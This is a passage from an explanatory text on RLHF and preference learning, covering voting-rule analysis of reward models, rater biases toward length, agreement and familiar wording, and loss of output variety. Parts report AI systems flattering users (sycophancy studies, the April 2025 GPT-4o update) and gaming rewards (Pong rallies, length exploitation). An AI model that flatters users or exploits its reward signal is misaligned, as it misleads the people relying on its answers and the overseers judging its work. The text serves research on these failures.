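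*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the loss function as a "hidden ballot box". Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that its voting rule is the Borda count, which scores a completion by the average probability that it beats another completion. If no single scale fits all the raters' choices, the reward model can't match the win rate of every pair. But training stops changing the rewards only when each completion's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Since a higher reward always means a higher average predicted win rate, the rewards rank completions in the same order as their Borda scores.

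The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 60% of raters rank short answers first, then medium, then long, while the other 40% rank medium first, then long, then short.

| Completion | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the short answer to each of the others, but the medium answer has the highest Borda score. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are 0 for short, 0.31 for medium and −1.24 for long. The reward model predicts that raters will prefer medium to short 58% of the time, but they actually do so 40% of the time. If β is 0.1 and the answers start out equally likely, the trained model writes medium answers about 21 times as often as short ones.

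This outcome is defensible because no rater puts the medium answer last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours compromises that most people find acceptable, and that its critics think this leads to blandness. The long answer's influence is harder to defend. If raters had never seen a long answer, the short answer would have had a higher reward than the medium one. With three versions of the long answer in the comparison, the medium answer's Borda score rises to 85% while the short answer's stays at 60%. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so the order of the rewards can depend on which versions are in the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives near-duplicates less weight, but it requires choosing how to measure similarity.

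The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like short answers ranked medium ones last, the medium answer's score would drop to 40% and the short answer would win. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but users whose choices serve as labels may care more about the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses a learning method called Median-of-MLEs, which is approximately proof against such manipulation. The paper itself studies rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. Its main example is random dictatorship, where one person, chosen at random, decides the outcome through their preferences.

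Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the raters are from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, which we score as −1, while the other 20% value it at 10. The average value is 1.2, so mentioning the grant does more good than harm, but 80% of comparisons go against it. The researchers prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank completions by average value. Training on numerical ratings could, if people gave accurate ones, but the researchers add that this would give more influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

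*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how far this missing information can lower a trained policy's average value in the worst case. The measure, called distortion, is the ratio of the highest average value that any policy could achieve to the average value that the trained policy achieves. Halpern and colleagues state the results in terms of a number η, which is larger the more reliably raters choose the completion they like better. For a policy trained on a Bradley–Terry reward without a KL penalty, the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². No method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. More reliable raters make the worst case worse because wavering between two completions shows that they are close in value, and raters who never waver don't provide that information.

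Disagreement often does less damage than in these worst cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if disagreement is the same kind of random noise for every completion, the rewards rank completions by their average value. Raters are also much less likely to disagree about whether a question should get an answer than about how long the answer should be.

### Models of disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model estimate a distribution of rewards for each completion. A response that is very helpful but harmful then gets a wide distribution, because some comparisons count strongly for it and others strongly against it. One can then score each completion cautiously, by the low end of its distribution, in this case the 1st percentile. On the mixed Anthropic data, this reduced the share of jailbreaks on which the harmful response scored higher from 25.1% to 13.4%,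 while agreement with raters on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This reduction depended on using the low end, because scoring by the average of the same distributions raised the share to 32.1%.

The method doesn't require a record of which criterion each rater used, and it can also show that something is missing from the data. The text explained 63% of the variation in rewards for the helpfulness comparisons and 53% for the harmlessness comparisons, but only 41% for the two together.

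Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy whose completions win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy, rather than one that maximises a single reward. Halpern and colleagues report that this method achieves the best possible worst-case distortion. In the example with three lengths, it would always write the short answer, which 40% of raters like least, whereas the reward model favours the medium one. The same rankings can therefore produce quite different models depending on the voting rule, and they don't determine which rule is right.

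If majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, Nash learning produces a mixture of all three. It can't train a model asked to flip a coin to answer heads and tails equally often, because the two answers tie in every comparison and any mixture is equally good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some links between such methods and social choice theory appear only in preprints and are not yet settled practice.

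No voting rule can represent people whose preferences were never collected. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT fits the "stated preferences of a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not human values more broadly. The contractors chose between completions, but OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions about difficult cases. Most of the customers who supplied the prompts came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so they were not typical of the people the models would affect.

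Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, or training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. They consider it impossible to satisfy everyone at once. Even with separate models for different groups, someone must decide which groups get one, and each model could still affect people outside its group.

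### Prompts unlike the ranked ones

More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English. A reward model that scored English answers by quality and French answers by length would still fit the English rankings. The trained model's behaviour in French therefore depends on how the networks generalise.

InstructGPT generalised fairly well. It could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although it often replied in English to prompts in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues showed this with selected examples and did not measure it systematically. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories, such as that a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few prompts with false premises. InstructGPT also produced much more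 toxic text than GPT-3 when explicitly asked for it. The raters had put helpfulness first during training, and the model apparently learned to follow such instructions too.

A reward model can rank a pair of completions wrongly even when all the raters agree on which is better. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for reward models that add up fixed features of the text with learned weights, and they mention an extension to more complex models. Such errors can happen because the same weights have to fit every comparison. For example, if a reward model scores completions only by length and raters prefer the longer one in most pairs, it will score the longer one higher even in a pair where every rater chose the shorter one. Real reward models use far more information, and the proof doesn't show how often they make such mistakes.

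One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the model changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Comparisons made later in training would have included these rallies, so raters could have ranked them lower. Ouyang and colleagues suggest asking raters to search for prompts that make the model behave badly, then adding these prompts to the data.

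Written principles can cover prompts that nobody has ranked. "Point out false premises" applies to the question about socks and to other questions that assume something false. A model still has to recognise a false premise, so principles also rely on generalisation. But people can read a principle and see which cases it was meant to cover, which is much harder to do with tens of thousands of rankings.

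## What raters reward without intending to: length, agreement and familiar wording

Without being asked to, raters tend to choose the longer of two similar answers, the one that agrees with the user, and the one with more familiar wording. Each habit changes the outcome of only a few comparisons in a hundred, but training can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose two answers are equally good, the model writes them equally often before training, and raters choose the longer one 55.7% of the time, at odds of about 1.26 to 1. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy raises these odds to the tenth power and writes the longer answer about ten times as often as the shorter one.

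### Length

The 55.7% comes from WebGPT, a public dataset of about 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to questions. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied it along with two datasets that don't rely on paid raters. In one, the preferred answer is the one with more votes on a Stack Exchange site. In the other, RLCD, a model wrote both responses, but one prompt asked for something unhelpful. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then applied PPO to a demonstration-tuned model with 7 billion parameters.

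The responses became longer in all three cases. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from the added length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the responses by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each range. If training had improved the responses in other ways, the reward should also have risen among responses of similar length.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
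|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

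On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from longer responses. The Stack Exchange responses were already close to the maximum length, so they had less room to grow. The WebGPT estimate is somewhat uncertain because few responses after training were as short as those before it. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more, and 15% of the gain was not due to length, so length was still the main source.

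The last row of the table comes from a test in which the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The reward is highest when the response has exactly this length, whatever it contains. Training on this formula gave about the same win rates as training on the learned reward.

Language models judged these comparisons, but a preference for long responses doesn't by itself explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues took eight samples from the starting model and kept the longest, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these responses were longer than those from the length-only training. The training must have changed something besides length. The researchers suspect the KL penalty, which discourages repetitive padding because such text is improbable under the starting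 model. Adding detail may therefore be a way to reach the target length with a smaller penalty. Without the penalty, the win rates for length-only training fell to 53% and 51%. The experiment doesn't show that longer answers are worse, and some are probably more informative, but it does show that the reward models contributed little beyond what a one-line formula could.

Length was more strongly linked to the reward models' scores than to the raters' choices. Always picking the longer response would match WebGPT's raters only 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between length and reward was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions for each pair during training and found that most pairs had almost no effect. The models made confident predictions mainly on a small set of easy pairs, in which raters had usually preferred the longer response. When the models were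 confidently wrong, they had nearly always favoured the longer response.

The most direct remedy is to balance the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses win equally often at every difference in length. This worked very well on Stack Exchange, where the trained model's responses averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and judges preferred them to the standard PPO model's 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted only 52.6% of choices correctly, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely fell.

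Changes to the reinforcement learning step gave similarly uneven results. Rescaling the rewards cut the average response on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no loss in win rate, but it made the models worse on the other two datasets. An explicit penalty for length stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets.

Some later corrections leave the comparisons unchanged and adjust how developers use them. The length correction in AlpacaEval 2 changes only the test and doesn't shorten the answers. For Tülu 3, Ai2 used a version of DPO that divides the change in each completion's log-probability by the number of tokens in that completion, so a long completion can't gain an advantage just by adding up small changes over more tokens. But if raters prefer longer answers because they are longer, that preference is still in the data.

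### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions when the user responded to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

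To see whether raters' choices encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the rater's choice:

P(a beats b) = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)

Each f is 1 if response a has more of the feature, −1 if b does, and 0 if they are equal. Each w is a weight the regression learns. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that adds up the features. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

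With everything else equal, a single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. The preference for agreement is therefore about as large as the preference for length in WebGPT. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so the preference for agreement usually competes with a preference for the truth.

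A correction is more likely to be preferred to an agreeable response if it includes an explanation. Sharma and colleagues scored responses to 266 common misconceptions with the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeable response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable response still won 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each agreeable response from 4,096 samples, so an ordinary model would rarely produce one as persuasive.

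Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses reduced wrong answers that matched the user's and repetition of the user's mistakes. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or demonstrations must have contributed. A base model trained on many polite conversations could well have learned to agree before any rater compared two responses.

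Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreement alone is a poor measure, because a model should agree with users who are right. They used a model to grade how strongly each response endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. In tests, the grader matched more than 90% of human labels. The table compares the responses raters preferred with the ones they rejected.

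| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This was often harmless, because the preference was strong where the user's claim was valid. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on responses to their own prompts, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. Unlike the regression, these figures don't separate agreement from other qualities that may have made a response better.

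Even if users are usually right in a dataset, a reward model may learn to favour agreement with them whether or not they are right, because rankings don't record why raters preferred an answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking each kind of claim separately and reweighting the data before training.

The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

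A small change in the weights given to different signals can make flattery score higher than honest criticism. Suppose the main signal scores honest criticism of a business plan 1 point above flattery, while users' ratings put flattery 2 points ahead. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, criticism leads by 0.4 points. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, flattery leads by 0.2. These users are rating flattery of themselves, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers judged the misconceptions of others.

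Test results before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. A trial based on user approval was unlikely to reveal the problem, since approval had helped cause it. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials go well. OpenAI's account of the testing is credible, but it can't show how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed, because the update combined several changes.

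Replacing human judges with models doesn't remove the risk of rewarding sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a model judge favour sycophantic responses. They trained a small Llama model on scores from judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judges had been told to emphasise a value than when they had been told to suppress it. For values chosen at random, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

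A prompt can raise or lower agreement without further training. Across 14 finished models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points. But when Sharma and colleagues began the conversation shown to Claude 2's preference model with a request for truthful answers, its choices became less sycophantic.

### Familiar wording

People find familiar text easier to read, and psychologists have found that they also tend to like it more and believe it more readily. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference typicality bias. They use a base model's probability for a text as a measure of how typical it is, and add this to the reward:

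r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the actual quality of the completion, π_ref is the base model (also used as the reference model), and α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, raters judge only quality.

The consequence follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies π_ref(y) by e^(r(y)/β). The second part of the reward turns into another power of the same probability, since e^((α/β) ln π_ref(y)) equals π_ref(y)^(α/β). Together:

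π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β) / Z

Training would keep equally good completions in their original proportions if raters had no bias toward familiar wording. The bias causes training to raise the completions' probabilities to a power greater than 1, so the most common one gains probability at the expense of the others. The table shows this effect for three equally good jokes.

| | α/β = 0 | α/β = 1 | α/β = 5 |
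|---|---|---|---|
| First joke | 50% | 65.8% | 95% |
| Second joke | 30% | 23.7% | 4.4% |
| Third joke | 20% | 10.5% | 0.4% |

The last column uses an exponent of 6. The sixth powers of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 0.015625, 0.000729 and 0.000064, and dividing each by their sum gives the percentages. Lowering the temperature to one sixth would have the same effect on these three probabilities. In the earlier coin example, equal rewards left the model's probability of heads at 70%, and this exponent would raise it to more than 99%.

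*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether the bias exists using HelpSteer, a dataset that rates correctness and overall helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimated strength of this preference, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

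This is good evidence for the direction of the bias, but the size of its effect is much less certain. The estimates use log-probabilities per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole completion. Suppose raters respond to the average per token, α is 0.57 and β is 0.1. The exponent is 6.7 for a one-token answer, but only about 1.06 for a 100-token answer, because the bias is spread over all the tokens. Responses matched on correctness can also differ in other ways, and raters may prefer a typical response because it is clearer.

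The bias could also slow the shift from continuing text to answering questions. In the earlier example, the base model was four times as likely to write more quiz questions as to answer correctly. If the answer's true quality is 3 points higher and β is 1, training without the bias makes the answer five times as likely as more questions. If the bias applies to whole completions with α at 0.57, training makes the answer only 2.3 times as likely, because more quiz questions are the more typical continuation. However, raters who know that someone asked a question may find an answer more natural than its probability under the base model suggests.

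Zhang and colleagues propose a way to restore variety without further training. A tuned model asked for a joke about coffee may give the same one every time. If it is asked for five jokes and the probability of each, it has to write a list, and the most probable list contains five different jokes. The researchers call this verbalized sampling and report that it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. By their measure, it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

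The probabilities in the prompt may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a simple prompt that asks for all the answers. On questions with many short answers, GPT-4o was asked for up to 1,000 answers and covered 94.1% of the possibilities with the simple prompt and 92.2% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling, covering 97.8% compared with 96.5% for the simple prompt. Most of the benefit on such questions seems to come from asking for a list, though this comparison doesn't test stories or poems.

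Other remedies change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that keep rare but good responses when selecting preference data, or that give unusual answers more weight in the objective. These methods push training towards preserving variety, which rankings of single completions can't do.

### Where variety is lost

In 2022, the pseudonymous researcher Janus drew attention to the loss of variety often called mode collapse. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same response to prompts that the base model continued in many different ways. When asked for random numbers, tuned models strongly favoured a few. Janus also described an OpenAI model that had learned to maximise positive sentiment and steered every text towards a wedding party, an extreme case of over-optimisation.

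OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 without reinforcement learning, on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the top score. This became known after Janus had attributed the model's behaviour to RLHF, so the observations remain valid but are evidence about a different method. Human judgement still shaped the model, because keeping only the highest-rated outputs favours whatever raters like. ChatGPT, which OpenAI did train with reinforcement learning, showed the same tendency. In 2023, researchers obtained 1,008 jokes from it, and over 90% of them were repetitions of the same 25 jokes.

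In 2023, Kirk and colleagues measured the effect of RLHF more systematically. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), they found that PPO made summaries more alike, both for the same text and across different texts, but they found no meaningful difference for instruction following.

Finding out which training stage causes the loss of variety requires a model with public checkpoints. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they generated 16 responses, converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between all pairs. This average measures variety and is zero if all 16 responses mean the same thing. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base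 model's variety.

| Olmo 3 version | Demonstration tuning | DPO | Verifiable-reward training | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons first | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, for conversation | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, no demonstrations or DPO | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think version's loss of variety happened before it was trained on any preference pairs. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to its roughly 2.3 million demonstrations, which came from only two models. Training a model to imitate two others does little to preserve ways of solving problems that neither of them uses. That left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and kept more variety until DPO.

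Ai2 started the Instruct version's demonstration tuning from the Think version's first checkpoint, so the two rows are not a clean comparison. The broader data must have restored some of the variety that the earlier tuning had removed. Models supplied the preference pairs, so the DPO figures don't measure human taste directly. Typicality bias in human rankings can explain the loss during demonstration tuning only to the extent that the teacher models had acquired that bias in their own training.

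Part of the loss of variety is an improvement, because the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a base model solves a problem in half of its 16 attempts and makes eight different mistakes in the others. If training makes every attempt correct, variety falls even though no correct solution has disappeared. To separate this effect, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct responses alone. On IFEval, 83% of the fall remained, compared with only 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, so most of the fall on MBPP came from the removal of errors.

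Creative writing has no wrong answers for tuning to remove, yet the Think and Instruct versions both lost 63% of the base model's variety. A model judge still preferred their stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. The RL-Zero versions kept almost all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. Someone who reads one story is probably better off with the Think or Instruct version, but someone who asks for thirty will notice the repetition. Counting different words would not have revealed this loss, because the vocabulary of these two versions became more varied as their stories became more alike.

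### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

The lost variety is still partly present in the tuned model. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it in a single request to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of attempts, and when they ruled out 42, it mostly switched to 37.

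To compare methods, Jang and colleagues used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a target of 70:30 and a result of 100:0, it is 0.3. Averaged over five targets, the distance was between 0.43 and 0.52 for eight ways of asking for one sample at a time, including step-by-step reasoning, but only 0.03 when the model described the distribution. A higher temperature can't solve the problem, because in some cases the favourite option scored 14 points above the next. Turning that into a 70:30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's service allows at most 2.

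The researchers also compared base models with their tuned versions. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's developers say they trained their tuned model on demonstrations without RLHF, so the effect does not require human rankings. In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after demonstrations, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after verifiable-reward training. Further pretraining on code did not increase the distance in Qwen2.5. Tuning towards responses is therefore a more likely cause than additional training alone, though even the base models failed on the targets with five options.

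The difference between describing and sampling matters for researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of 100 people and questions from American opinion surveys. They tested some combinations of person and question 50 times each, and in 57% of these the model gave the same answer every time. The simulated people's pooled answers were an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. When the model was instead asked once how the population would answer, the distance fell to 0.22. Evidently, the tuned model could still estimate fairly well how opinions vary, but tuning had made it unable to reproduce that variation one answer at a time.

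### Models that are too varied

Some tuned models have the opposite problem. Skobelev and colleagues compare the variety of a model's responses with that of human responses to the same prompt. Their measure starts from the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses are the same:

C = Σ p(y)²

For the three jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the collision probability, or the chance that two draws give the same joke, is 0.38. After training with α/β at 5, it is 0.91. Dividing the model's collision probability by the human one gives a ratio above 1 if the model repeats itself more than people do, and below 1 if it does so less. If people told the jokes in the original proportions, the trained model's ratio would be 2.4.

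On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers varied less than people's. For programming problems, the researchers measured how similar two programs were in structure instead of whether they matched exactly. These ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs resembled each other less than human solutions did. Some of this extra variety may not be useful, because the human programs had all been accepted as correct and the models' programs had not.

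Further tuning on human responses moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of a model and its target can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. A model that closely matches the distribution of human answers must therefore have about as much variety as those answers do. Demonstration tuning removed most of the variety in Olmo 3 Think but restored it in these experiments. Both cases used the same kind of loss, but the answers the model learned to imitate came from different sources.
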